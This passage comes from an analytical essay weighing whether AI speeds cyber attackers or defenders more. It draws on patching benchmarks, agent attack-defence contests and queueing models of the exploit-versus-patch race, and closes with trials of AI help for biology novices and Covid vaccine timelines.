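Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, gave AI agents 112 old bugs from 84 open-source projects. They then ran the agents' patches through the tests that each project's developers had written for their own fix. Patches by Opus 4.7, the model behind Anthropic's 2,100, stopped the known crash in 90.2% of cases but passed the developers' tests in only 60.7%. About a third of the patches that stopped the crash therefore failed the developers' tests.

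A patch that fails the stricter check may still have closed the flaw. In one bug, a PHP function that produces a range of values crashed on certain mixtures of numbers and other data. The developers' fix still accepts a number paired with a number written as text, as PHP programmers expect. Another plausible patch rejects that combination with an error, which is safe but could break websites that rely on the old behaviour.

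The projects' older tests hardly help tell good patches from bad ones, since 94.6% of Opus 4.7's patches passed them. A company that installed every patch that passed its existing tests would probably install most of the faulty ones.

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 agents on 213 tasks in C and C++. It used variants of each crashing input to check whether the flaw was still reachable, and compared the patched program's output on harmless inputs with that of a correct version. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with the model GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped the original crash in 97.2% of tasks. On the harder checks, 18% of its patches failed against the variants and 29% failed on normal behaviour, with some failing both, which left 59.2% fully valid.

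| Test | AI agent | Stopped the known crash | Passed all the stricter checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | 77.7% | 43.8% |
| Le and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 60.7% |
| Shen and colleagues | Atlantis, winner of the AI Cyber Challenge, with newer models | 92.0% | 48.4% |
| Shen and colleagues | Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 56.8% |
| Shen and colleagues | Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 59.2% |

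A patch for mruby, which runs Ruby programs, shows how a fix can fail. One part of mruby prepared a function's arguments wrongly, and a later part then read memory it should not have. The agent added a check where the program crashed but did not correct the original mistake, so a similar operation on a different type of data could still read the wrong memory.

Shen and colleagues deliberately chose hard tasks, in which the flaw's cause lies away from the point of the crash, so 59% is probably too low for flaws in general. Tests on old, public flaws can give rates that are too high, because a model may have seen the real fix in training. On an earlier benchmark of that type, about a quarter of the agents' patches closely resembled the historical ones. Le and colleagues also used old bugs, so their results may be too favourable. In the harder test, all 11 agents failed on 67 of the 213 tasks,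 and a budget up to five times as large barely raised the success rate.

Human reviewers found similar problems in patches for the contest's planted flaws. Zhang and colleagues gave these flaws, and the inputs that triggered them, to two simpler agents that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much older model. Of the patches that passed every automatic check, the reviewers rejected 20 of 53 from one agent and 26 of 57 from the other. One kind of wrong patch capped the number of repetitions in an endless loop without correcting the mistake that caused it. Another removed a crash but made an image library produce wrong colours at the edges of pictures. Running the models cost about $341 in total, while the manual review took two person-weeks.

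The type of flaw matters too, though studies disagree about which types are hard to patch. *Why LLMs Fail* (Al-Maamari, 2026) analysed 319 AI-written patches for 64 Java flaws and found only 24.8% fully correct. Endless loops were the easiest type in that study, with 45% fixed. In the contest, endless loops made up four of the seven Java flaws for which neither the finalists nor the two simpler agents produced a valid patch.

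It is fairer to compare AI patches with human patches than with perfect ones. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) notes that even developers who know a program well often fix the symptom and miss the cause. *VulnRepairEval* (2025) lists real cases, including one in which an incomplete fix to PyYAML, a Python library for reading configuration files, later let attackers run their own code. Neither paper reports how often human patches fail, so they don't show whether 59% is worse than an ordinary maintainer would manage under time pressure.

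An AI that writes correct patches only some of the time can still save a maintainer time. Suppose the maintainer needs w hours to write a patch by hand and r hours to review one from the AI, and a share q of the AI's patches are correct. If the maintainer always catches the wrong ones and rewrites them by hand, the average time per patch is r + (1 − q)w. This saves time only if r is less than qw.

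The volunteer with ten hours a week, who needs an hour to check a report and four to write a patch, can fix two flaws a week. If 60% of AI patches are right, each takes an hour to review, and the volunteer writes the rest, the time per flaw falls from 5 hours to 3.6, and the volunteer fixes about 2.8 a week. The gain disappears if review takes 2.4 hours. Even if every AI patch were right, checking the report and reviewing the patch would still take two hours per flaw, limiting the volunteer to five a week. AI patching helps here, but much less than a tenfold increase in reports would require.

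### Keeping the service running

A company also has to keep its systems working while it fixes them. *Cybersecurity AI*, the study that pitted AI agents against each other, measured how much this requirement weakens the defence. It ran 23 contests on the training platform Hack The Box, in which two teams each had an identical Linux machine with flaws in it. Each team had one agent to attack the other's machine and one to defend its own, all using Claude Sonnet 4. The defending agent had full administrator access to its machine, while the attacking agent had only its target's address.

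In each 15-minute match, teams could earn up to 300 points for capturing secret files from the opponent's machine and up to 200 for keeping their own services available. Each of the 23 matches had two teams, so the study has 46 results for attack and 46 for defence.

| Outcome | Teams out of 46 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker got into the other machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defender patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
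| Defender patched a flaw and kept services fully available | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defender did both and no attacker got in | 7 | 15.2% |

Defenders had a clear lead on plain patching. If both roles were equally successful, chance alone would produce such a lead only about 2% of the time. But only 11 of the 25 teams that patched a flaw also kept their services fully available. Agents often changed unrelated settings, such as those for remote login.

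Twelve of the 23 matches ended in a draw, and availability also decided ten of the other 11. In those ten, the teams had equal attack scores, and the team whose services stayed up longer won. Patching can't explain all the lost uptime, though, because in two matches both teams lost points for availability without patching anything.

In the study, attack and defence did not differ significantly once the service had to stay up, but this doesn't show that they were equal. With only 46 teams, the results are compatible with attackers being anywhere from 22 percentage points ahead to 14 behind. If defenders also had to keep every intruder out, the range is from 30 points ahead to 4 behind. The measures of success aren't equivalent either. An attacker who got in had only begun the attack, and just one team gained full control of the other machine. A defender who patched one flaw may have left others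 open.

The contests weren't fully autonomous, because people sometimes had to redirect the agents. Alias Robotics, which makes the software that ran the agents, took part in the study, and the paper ends by urging defenders to adopt that software. Newer models patch better. Claude Sonnet 4 was the weakest model in Le and colleagues' test, and its patches passed the developers' checks 43.8% of the time. But attacking agents have improved as well, and I know of no repeat of the contests with current models.

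A real company that wanted to avoid breaking its services would also test the patch on a copy first, which takes time that the contest didn't allow.

### Installing the patch

Automatic updates remove much of the delay in patching where software makers can use them. Browsers and phones download new versions by themselves, and the owner may only have to restart. The maker of PaperCut released its patches four days before the AI-assisted attacker started work on an exploit, so any organisation whose server had updated itself by then would have escaped that campaign. Anthropic advises software makers to make updates as easy as possible and to be more persistent with users running versions with known flaws.

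An automatic update can also spread a mistake to every machine at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Software makers limit this risk by sending an update to a small share of machines first and waiting for complaints. AI could monitor those machines and detect faults sooner, but some faults appear only after days of normal use.

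Live patching replaces faulty code in a program while it is running, so the machine doesn't have to restart. Linux distributors and Microsoft offer it for some operating-system fixes. It suits small corrections, but a fix that changes how a program arranges its data in memory is much harder to apply live, because the running program already holds data in the old arrangement. The four-line fix for the Linux kernel in October 2026 looks like a good candidate, but live patching could not have helped owners before their distributors released a fix.

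AI and live patching address different delays. In the earlier example, a company needed ten days to test a patch and then waited 15 days on average for its monthly maintenance window. If AI made the testing ten times as fast, the total would fall from 25 days to 16. Live patching alone would remove the wait and leave ten days of testing. With both, the patch would be in place after one day, but the company would still have to trust the AI's tests enough to change a running system.

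Network-level blocking protects a machine without changing it, by using a firewall to reject incoming traffic that looks like the attack. AI could write such a rule soon after a flaw becomes known, and a mistaken rule is easier to withdraw than a faulty patch. Small organisations don't have to do this themselves. Lohn points out that a target can contract out part of its defence. One provider can then block an attack for all its customers at once.

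Blocking malicious input at the firewall gives defenders time to patch but seldom replaces the patch. A firewall rule has a weakness similar to that of a patch that stops only one crash, because an attacker may rewrite the input so that it no longer matches the rule. A broad rule may block legitimate traffic. The firewall also has to be able to inspect the input, so in the case of the flawed video library, it could not stop a malformed file that reaches a television on a USB stick or through an encrypted connection it can't read.

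Some delays would remain even if the AI's patches were perfect. A hospital or railway may have to show that a changed system is still safe before using it again. In the United States, manufacturers of medical devices can generally fix security flaws without new regulatory approval, but they still have to check that the device works. A manager may also want to approve each change because the company will bear the loss if it fails. Better evidence about the patches could make such approvals quicker or unnecessary for low-risk machines.

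Old equipment is the hardest to patch. If the manufacturer has closed or stopped supporting the device, an AI may have no source code to work from. Even with a patch, the owner may be unable to install it, because many devices accept only software digitally signed by the manufacturer. These owners depend on measures that don't need a patch. Anthropic recommends safer default settings, a second proof of identity at login, and detailed logs that help staff notice an intruder.

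### Which defenders benefit

AI can relieve the work of writing patches, at least where the people who find the flaws own the code. It only partly relieves the work of making sure patches are correct, since it reduces the work per patch but people still have to review the result. The one controlled contest suggests that unsupervised agents lose much of their advantage when they also have to keep services running, though it used a model that newer ones have overtaken. Whether AI can relieve deployment depends on who controls the machines.

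A company that runs its own web service is best placed to benefit. It can write the patch, test it on a few servers and install it on the rest the same day, so AI could speed up nearly every step. The maker of a phone app or browser is nearly as well placed if users have automatic updates switched on. The operator of a water pump may still have to wait months for the next shutdown to install a patch, even if writing it takes 45 minutes instead of two weeks.

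## What happens if both sides get the same speed-up?

Attackers and defenders can often use the same models, so the bottleneck argument also has to hold when both sides speed up together. Murphy and Stone note that Garfinkel and Dafoe examined in 2019 what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. Later papers model the race between exploit and patch mathematically, and they reach different answers because they make different assumptions about which rates increase and where the flaws come from.

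### The race after a flaw becomes public

Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, modelled this race with data from before capable AI. For each day after a flaw became public, they estimated the share of systems an attacker could break into by multiplying the share still unpatched by the chance that an exploit existed.

The share of affected machines that are exposed depends on three delays. Half of the patches that were not ready at disclosure came out within about ten days, but a typical patch took 100 days to reach half of the affected machines. About half of all flaws had an exploit within 50 days. On these figures, the exposed share peaks at 41% on day 55 and is still 8.5% after a year. The model covers only the 22% of flaws that became public before a patch was ready.

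They then changed the delays. Their fitted curves imply the following shares for day 100.

| Change | Systems exposed on day 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| Patches written instantly | 31% |
| Patches installed five times as fast | 10% |
| Exploits written instantly | 60% |
| Exploits and patches both written instantly | 50% |
| All three steps five times as fast | 3% |

If AI removes the writing time on both sides, defenders end up worse off, because installation is their slowest step and hasn't changed. If everything becomes five times as fast, exposure still peaks at 41%, but it does so on day 11 and ends five times sooner. Lohn and Jackson therefore recommend working on installation before patch-writing. Their shorter report for policymakers, *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022), says that installing patches five times as fast would cut exposure on day 100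 "by 400 percent", which must mean to about a quarter of its original level.

The PaperCut attacker had an exploit working against a real victim in under four hours. This is close to the row with instant exploits, except that the patch was already out. The installation delay comes from a 2015 study, and Lohn and Jackson note that patch adoption has been getting faster.

Their model of phishing shows how hard it is to define an equal improvement. The attacker sends a company several emails and succeeds if somebody clicks and neither a person nor a filter reports any of them. With a click rate of 3%, the attacker does best by sending 26 emails, for a 28% chance of success. An AI that writes as well as a person tailoring each message raises the click rate tenfold, which increases the chance of success to 84%. To bring it back to 28%, the filter has to catch 25% of the emails instead of 1%, a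 25-fold improvement. Even then, the attacker needs only two emails per company, so 26 emails now cover 13 companies.

### Searching faster and searching better

Lohn and Jackson also modelled discovery itself. The rate at which a searcher finds new flaws in a program falls over time as

R = C / t^α

where C is the rate in the first week, t is the number of weeks, and α measures how quickly new flaws become harder to find. If α is above 1, the total number of flaws the searcher will ever find is limited. If α is below 1, the total has no limit.

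Simple fuzzing, which feeds a program random malformed inputs until it crashes, had an α of 2 to 4. With α = 3 and an estimated starting rate of 85.5 flaws a week, a fuzzer finds about 43 flaws in all, nearly all within a few months. People in a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reports, had an α of about 0.4. They started at six flaws a week but would still find one every two weeks after ten years.

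A fuzzer that runs ten times as fast finds the same 43 flaws sooner, perhaps before the software comes out. But a searcher with human-like inventiveness who works ten times as fast finds about four times as many flaws in the same period, and keeps finding more. Lohn and Jackson conclude that faster tools help defenders, while more inventive ones could do harm by continually finding new flaws that defenders have to repair and attackers can use.

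The conclusion depends on the assumption that a hidden flaw is safer than a reported one. It also leaves out flaws that attackers would have found anyway.

### Attackers who attract more attackers

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, from October 2026, adds attackers whose number depends on how long a flaw stays open. Flaws appear at random at a steady average rate. Each stays hidden until the defender finds it, then waits in a queue. The defender patches one flaw at a time, in order of discovery.

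Suppose 0.8 flaws appear per unit of time and the defender can patch 1. The paper doesn't specify the unit, which could be a week or a month. The spare patching rate, s, is the difference, 0.2. By a standard result in queueing theory, the average time from joining the queue to the finished patch is 1/s, or 5 units. The flaw spends 4 of those units waiting and 1 being patched. If the defender's discovery rate, d, is 0.25, a flaw also stays hidden for an average of 1/d, or 4 units, before it joins the queue. The average flaw is therefore open for 9 units.

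Meanwhile, attackers discover the flaw by themselves at a rate v, and each active attacker draws in others at a rate a, for example by sharing a tool. Each attacker uses the flaw at a rate x and then leaves. The crowd's net growth rate is g = a − x. The expected number of attackers on a flaw of age t is

n(t) = (v/g) × (exp(gt) − 1)

so the crowd grows exponentially if g is positive. Multiplying n(t) by x and adding it up over time gives the expected number of exploits by age t:

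N(t) = (xv/g) × [(exp(gt) − 1)/g − t]

The last step is to average N(t) over all the ages at which a patch might arrive. The chance that a flaw is still open falls roughly as exp(−dt) or exp(−st), whichever is slower. The number of exploits grows as exp(gt). The average is finite only if the chance falls faster than the exploits grow, so g has to be smaller than both d and s. In that case the expected number of exploits per flaw is

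E = (xv/g) × [(ds / ((d − g)(s − g)) − 1)/g − 1/d − 1/s]

In the paper's baseline, a is 0.4, x is 0.25 and v is 0.4, so g is 0.15. The fraction with d and s is 0.05/0.005 = 10. The bracket is then 9/0.15 − 4 − 5 = 51, and multiplying by 0.1/0.15 gives 34 exploits per flaw. Growth, at 0.15, is below both defensive rates, the lower of which is spare patching at 0.20.

The paper then doubles both sides' abilities, so attackers arrive and recruit twice as fast, and the defender finds and patches flaws twice as fast. Growth becomes 0.8 − 0.25 = 0.55, discovery becomes 0.50, and spare patching becomes 2 − 0.8 = 1.20. Attacker growth has almost quadrupled while discovery has only doubled. Discovery is now slower than the attackers' growth, so the expected number of exploits is unbounded.

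### What "unbounded" means

Each flaw suffers a finite number of exploits, but the average over all flaws is infinite. This is because a few flaws that stay open very long attract so many attackers that they outweigh the rest. The formulas give these figures after the doubling.

| Age of the flaw | Share of flaws still open | Expected exploits by that age |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 1.2% | about 157 |
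| 20 units | 1 in 13,000 | about 40,000 |
| 30 units | 1 in 1.9 million | about 9.7 million |

Every ten units, the share still open falls about 148-fold but the number of exploits rises about 245-fold, so later rows add more to the average than earlier ones.

Most flaws do less damage after the doubling. The median flaw is open for 2.3 units instead of 7.5, and the expected number of exploits for a flaw open that long falls from 4.3 to 0.8. A company with a few dozen flaws could easily see an improvement even though its theoretical average damage is infinite.

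The infinity also depends on the model's assumption that the supply of attackers and victims is unlimited. The paper includes a variant in which each attacker's power to attract others fades over time at rate b. In that variant, the expected number of exploits can't exceed exp(a/b), which is about 148 for one of the paper's pairs of values, a = 0.5 and b = 0.1.

*AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports figures from VulnCheck that make it look unlikely that a growing number of attackers are pursuing every flaw. Researchers found 1,061 flaws with the help of AI in the first half of 2026, and 14 of them had confirmed attacks, about the same share as for flaws in general. Attackers do seem to be getting faster, as the median time from disclosure to the first confirmed attack fell from 120 days to 80.

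### Which rates double

The unbounded result depends on the paper's assumption that the rate of new flaws and the rate at which each attacker uses a flaw and leaves stay constant instead of doubling. The first and fourth rows below come from the paper, and the others apply its formula to different assumptions.

| Assumption | Attacker growth | Discovery | Spare patching | Exploits per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
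| Baseline | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 34 |
| Both sides 1.2 times as fast | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 18 |
| Both sides 1.5 times as fast | 0.35 | 0.375 | 0.70 | 34 |
| Both sides twice as fast | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.20 | unbounded |
| The same, and each attacker also uses flaws twice as fast | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 6.6 |
| Both sides twice as fast, with the defence split evenly | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 3.8 |
| Everything twice as fast, including new flaws | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 34 |

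A small equal speed-up helps the defender here because it relieves the patching queue. A larger one hurts, and the average is unbounded at speed-ups of about 1.67 times or more. If each attacker also uses flaws twice as fast, the average drops to 6.6, because attackers in this model leave after one exploit and so have less time to recruit others. Real attackers may not leave, however, as the PaperCut attacker used the same exploit on hundreds of systems.

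The defender can also avoid the unbounded result by moving effort from patching to discovery. The paper proves that, for a fixed total of the two rates, the defender does best when the discovery rate equals the spare patching rate. The proof assumes that a unit of discovery takes as much effort as a unit of patching, which few security teams would find realistic.

The last row is the purest case of an equal speed-up, which is like changing the unit of time. Each flaw is still exploited 34 times, but twice as many flaws appear each month, so monthly exploits double. Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, found the same in a simpler model, where a flaw leaves the queue when someone patches or exploits it. When they made new flaws, exploits and patches all four times as frequent, the backlog did not change, but exploits rose from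 2.06 to 8.24 per unit of time. When only patching stayed at its old speed, exploits rose to 13.23.

These figures look somewhat too low. In the last case, 20 flaws arrive per unit of time and the defender can patch at most 2.5, so in a steady state at least 17.5 must end in an exploit. The direction of the result is the same with or without this correction.

Yun and colleagues also give a reason to doubt the boundary between finite and unbounded averages. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* assumes that very long delays become exponentially rare, but Yun and colleagues found many more long delays than that in records of 4,410 flaws from 260 open-source projects. If the chance that a flaw stays open falls only as a power of its age, any exponential growth eventually outweighs that decline, so the average would be unbounded at every positive rate of attacker growth, even in the baseline. Two researchers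 worked on both papers.

The rates in the worked example are all invented, but some real ones can be estimated. *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing* (Etcibasi, Dobos and Koksal, 2026) infers patching capacity from the dates when organisations recorded and closed flaws.

### A flood of old flaws

*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, from June 2026, predicts that faster discovery can overwhelm defenders. Its model starts with a stock of hidden flaws that developers keep adding to. In each period the defender finds a fixed share of the stock, and AI multiplies that share by k. The genuine findings join a backlog, which the defender clears at a limited rate. The backlog starts to grow when

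k × (share found per period) × (hidden flaws) × (share of findings that need a fix) > repair capacity

Suppose a company's software contains 1,000 hidden flaws. Each month, developers add 10 more and the company finds 1% of the hidden flaws, or 10. Every flaw it finds needs a fix, and the company can fix 20 a month. Discovery can double in speed before a backlog of unfixed flaws starts to build.

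If discovery becomes ten times as fast, the company at first finds 100 flaws a month. As the stock of undiscovered flaws shrinks towards 100, the rate falls back towards 10 a month. After 22 months it drops below the repair capacity, with 580 known flaws waiting to be fixed. The company doesn't clear this backlog until seven and a half years after the start. If it could fix 40 flaws a month, the backlog would peak at 270 and be gone after 28 months. If AI also made repairs ten times as fast, there would be no backlog.

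The paper's simulations cover 260 connected systems over 70 time steps, with discovery sped up by factors of 1 to 10. Faster discovery led to larger backlogs and quicker break-ins. Each known but unrepaired flaw raises the chance of a break-in, and break-ins spread along the connections. Overload also makes triage worse, so a dangerous flaw may wait behind harmless ones.

The simulations also compared two remedies when discovery was eight times as fast, in a network where a few systems have most of the connections. Doubling repair capacity cut a measure of how far break-ins spread from 0.84 to 0.59. Weakening the connections by 60% cut it only to 0.79, and doing both cut it to 0.55. These results contradict the abstract's claim that dividing such a network can work better than faster repairs. All the inputs are synthetic, and according to the paper the results should be treated as qualitative.

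### Why the models disagree

In the *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* model, faster discovery always helps the defender, and discovery that is too slow causes the unbounded result. But in the *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* model, faster discovery can only add to the danger unless repairs keep up.

One reason is that *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* describes only the long run. A flaw that the defender finds sooner joins the queue sooner, but the number joining per month still equals the number that appear, so faster discovery can't lengthen the queue for long. The model's hidden stock averages only 3.2 flaws (0.8 appear per unit of time, and each stays hidden for 4 units). Doubling the discovery rate moves about 1.6 of them into the queue once, and the doubled patching team clears them in little more than one unit. The simulations also leave out the first 10,000 flaws so that start-up effects don't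 influence the averages. In the invented company, by contrast, the hidden stock equals 100 months of new flaws, and most of the damage happens while it drains.

In both models, once the old stock of flaws is gone, the company finds about as many flaws as its developers add, whatever the value of k.

The two papers also differ on how dangerous an undiscovered flaw is. In *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, attackers search by themselves, so a flaw the defender hasn't found is as dangerous as one waiting to be repaired. In *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, only known, unrepaired flaws raise the risk. Both views oversimplify, because attackers find unreported flaws themselves and can also learn of flaws from reports or published patches.

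Before the speed-up, the invented company had 1,000 unfixed flaws, all hidden. When the backlog peaks, it has 780, of which 200 are hidden and 580 known. If known flaws are no more dangerous than hidden ones, the company is already safer. If a known flaw is more than about 1.4 times as dangerous as a hidden one, the company is temporarily worse off. That ratio probably varies a great deal, because a public issue on cURL's site reveals much more to attackers than a confidential report to a maintainer.

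*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* also treats a flaw as gone once the patch is finished, so it leaves out the months owners take to install it. Lohn and Jackson found that delay most important. None of these models includes the defender's ability to pick out the few flaws that attackers would use, which could matter more than the speed of any step.

### Whether the stock runs low

If the surge of 2026 consists mostly of old flaws, it will pass, and temporary help with triage and patching could be enough for defenders to handle it. Mozilla takes this view in its April announcement, which says that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can now find them all. Every flaw its engineers had seen from Mythos Preview was one that an elite human researcher could have found.

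There is some evidence of a large stock of old, undiscovered flaws. Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* (2026) reports Palo Alto Networks' claim that its system found 14,090 flaws in open-source projects, only 85 of which matched anything already documented. About 92% were of types that fuzzers seldom catch, such as failing to check what a user may do after checking who they are. Many could have been there for years. The company has not named the projects, so outsiders can't check its findings.

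It is much less clear that anyone is close to emptying the stock of flaws. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) describes how the hobbyist who maintains radare2, a program for analysing software, had fixed everything he found with one of OpenAI's security tools early in the year. In October he received 372 more reports from Anthropic's scanner and saw no false alarms among them. Similarly, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports that a newer model found 81 more flaws in Firefox after the spring clean-up. That is fewer than the 271 in Firefox 150, but without knowing how long each model searched, one can't tell whether Firefox is running out of flaws. In Lohn and Jackson's terms, each new tool may be more inventive and not just faster, so it can find many flaws even after an earlier tool has stopped finding any.

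Saxe (2026), in *Even superintelligent AI can’t just fix all the security bugs*, doubts that even far stronger AI could fix every security bug. Programs never specify exactly what people want from them, so a tool can't always tell a bug from intended behaviour. Modern software also runs across many organisations that don't share their code with one another.

New flaws also keep appearing, and they may become harder to find. Mozilla warns in a footnote that greater use of AI in software development could make programs too complex for people to understand, and that bugs could then grow more complex at least as fast as tools get better at finding them. AI-written code could also increase the number of new flaws. Suppose it raised the number at the invented company from 10 to 25 a month while the team could still fix only 20. Once the old stock had drained, the backlog would grow by five flaws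 a month for as long as that lasted, and a better search tool could not stop it.

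## Does the argument hold in biology?

Software could be a special case, because copying a finished exploit or patch takes almost no work. Biology has the same dual-use problem, but much of the work is physical. A Google DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times that information AI uses to make a vaccine can also "create a bioweapon" (reported in Chivers, 2026, *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*). If the bottleneck argument is general, this shared knowledge should help attackers and defenders unequally, depending on what each still has to do.

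### What holds back misuse

Biological attacks are rare partly because few people want to carry them out. The biosecurity professionals Olvera interviewed for *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* said pathogens make bad weapons because nobody can aim a virus or time its spread. AI makes some of the planning easier, but it does the same for bombs and cyberattacks, so Olvera sees little change so far in which weapon an attacker would choose. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* adds that people with the motive rarely have the expertise and resources.

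For people who do try to build a bioweapon, information is probably not the main difficulty. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* reports that instructions for most of the relevant techniques were published decades ago. Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain by practice and can't easily write down, and biologists usually learn it from a mentor in the laboratory. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera concludes that AI helps with research and planning, but that facilities, materials and hands-on work remain obstacles.

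In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak of SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, disagree about the hands-on work. They argue that the term “tacit knowledge” groups together skills of very different difficulty. Expert judgement takes years to develop, but many students and amateurs learn basic laboratory skills within weeks. They think security professionals rely too heavily on inexperience to prevent misuse.

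### A trial with 153 novices

The largest public test of whether AI helps beginners in a laboratory is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked through tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI. Both groups had 39 four-hour sessions and no teacher.

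Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, which was the study's preregistered main measure. The difference was far too small to distinguish from chance. On one of those tasks, growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

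Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an 85.5% probability that it helps at all. The interval around the 1.4 estimate includes no effect and even a lower chance of success. This is weaker evidence than the main measure because they chose the analysis only after seeing the low completion rates.

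Novices gained much more when the tasks were on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. In the table, a ratio of 1 means AI made no difference.

| Measure | Result with AI relative to internet only | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core tasks, as counted | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
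| Completed the core tasks, combined model | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| Success on a typical laboratory task, combined model | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |
| Accuracy on computer tasks, Zhang, Knight and colleagues | 4.16 | 2.63 to 6.87 |

Fewer people in the AI group completed the core tasks, but the combined model still estimates that AI helped with them because it also uses results from the other tasks, where the AI group mostly did better.

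### Why help with single steps may not show in the result

Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 steps within the tasks, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Suppose 50 of 100 novices reach the hardest step without AI and 70 of 100 reach it with AI. If one in ten of those who reach the step passes it, five people finish without AI and seven with it. AI has brought 40% more people to the hardest step, but a difference of two finishers could easily be due to chance. If the 20 extra people are weaker than the others, the difference may disappear.

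Olvera calculates that a plan with seven steps, each with a 50% chance of working, succeeds less than 1% of the time. Raising two of the steps to 75% increases the plan's chance of success only to 1.8%. But the chances multiply, so small gains at every step compound. If AI raised all seven steps from 50% to 71%, which is the trial's 1.42-fold estimate, the plan would succeed 9% of the time, more than eleven times as often. The slowest-step rule doesn't strictly apply here, since an improvement at any step raises the overall chance in proportion, but a very hard step still keeps that chance low.

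The trial was too small to settle the question. Its planners had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, but only 6.6% of the internet group did. At that rate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised completion to about 12%.

Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted completion rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. In an account published by METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, one of the trial's researchers says the trial's result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. The researcher also warns that participants may have been slow to learn how to use the models well. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to ask what had gone wrong.

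### Lack of skill or bad advice

A low completion rate doesn't show which step stopped people. From the trial's records, the obstacle at first seemed to be the laboratory work. In the cloning task, one of the three core tasks, participants had to choose materials from a supplied list and then do the laboratory work. By the original count, 56 people in the AI group chose correctly, but only 12 of them (21%) finished the task.

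Rodriguez, Mak and Admans checked the participants' notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND. Many participants had requested both correct and wrong materials, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had made choices that could have worked, so the success rate at the bench could have been as high as 41%. The models had often given incorrect advice. Joe Torres, who helped run the trial, told Hindustan Times (*How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*) that their answers often "looked plausible but were wrong".

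Part of the apparent shortage of hands-on skill was therefore a shortage of good advice, which better models can supply. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly worded questions better. This doesn't show that novices using those models would finish more often, because the 29 may have been more able than the rest, and many of them failed even after choosing correctly.

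The trial partly supports Jia and colleagues. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher or AI, but the later tasks were much harder for both groups. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials, so the trial didn't test how far a lack of either holds people back. Companies that make DNA to order can make materials harder to get by screening requests, as Bengio and colleagues describe.

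Forecasters also expect other obstacles to remain. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they gave double the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak if a later trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. This is opinion, not measurement, but it implies that they expect much of the gain in the laboratory not to carry over to the risk of an outbreak.

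### What holds back vaccines and treatments

Vaccine developers have to show that their product is safe, which takes most of the development time. Someone who wants to cause harm doesn't have to do this. China shared the genetic sequence of the Covid virus on 11 January 2020, and Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled the design of their vaccine two days later. The first volunteer received a dose on 16 March, and the US regulator authorised emergency use on 18 December.

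Designing the vaccine took 2 of the 342 days, so an AI that did it instantly would have shortened the total by 0.6%. Testing in people took 277 days, or 81%. Halving the testing time would have brought the vaccine out in less than seven months instead of eleven.

Some of the testing time is hard to shorten. Volunteers received two doses four weeks apart, and the regulator wanted about two months of observation after the second. The main trial also had to wait until enough of its 30,000 volunteers caught Covid. At the first analysis, 95 had fallen ill, 90 of them in the placebo group. More volunteers or a faster-spreading epidemic would have produced those cases sooner, but a better design tool would not have.

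The two-day design also depended on years of earlier research into related coronaviruses. The US government paid for large-scale manufacture before the trial results were in, which removed another delay. Distribution then became a bottleneck for much of the world. At the start of 2022, only about one person in ten in low-income countries had received a first dose.

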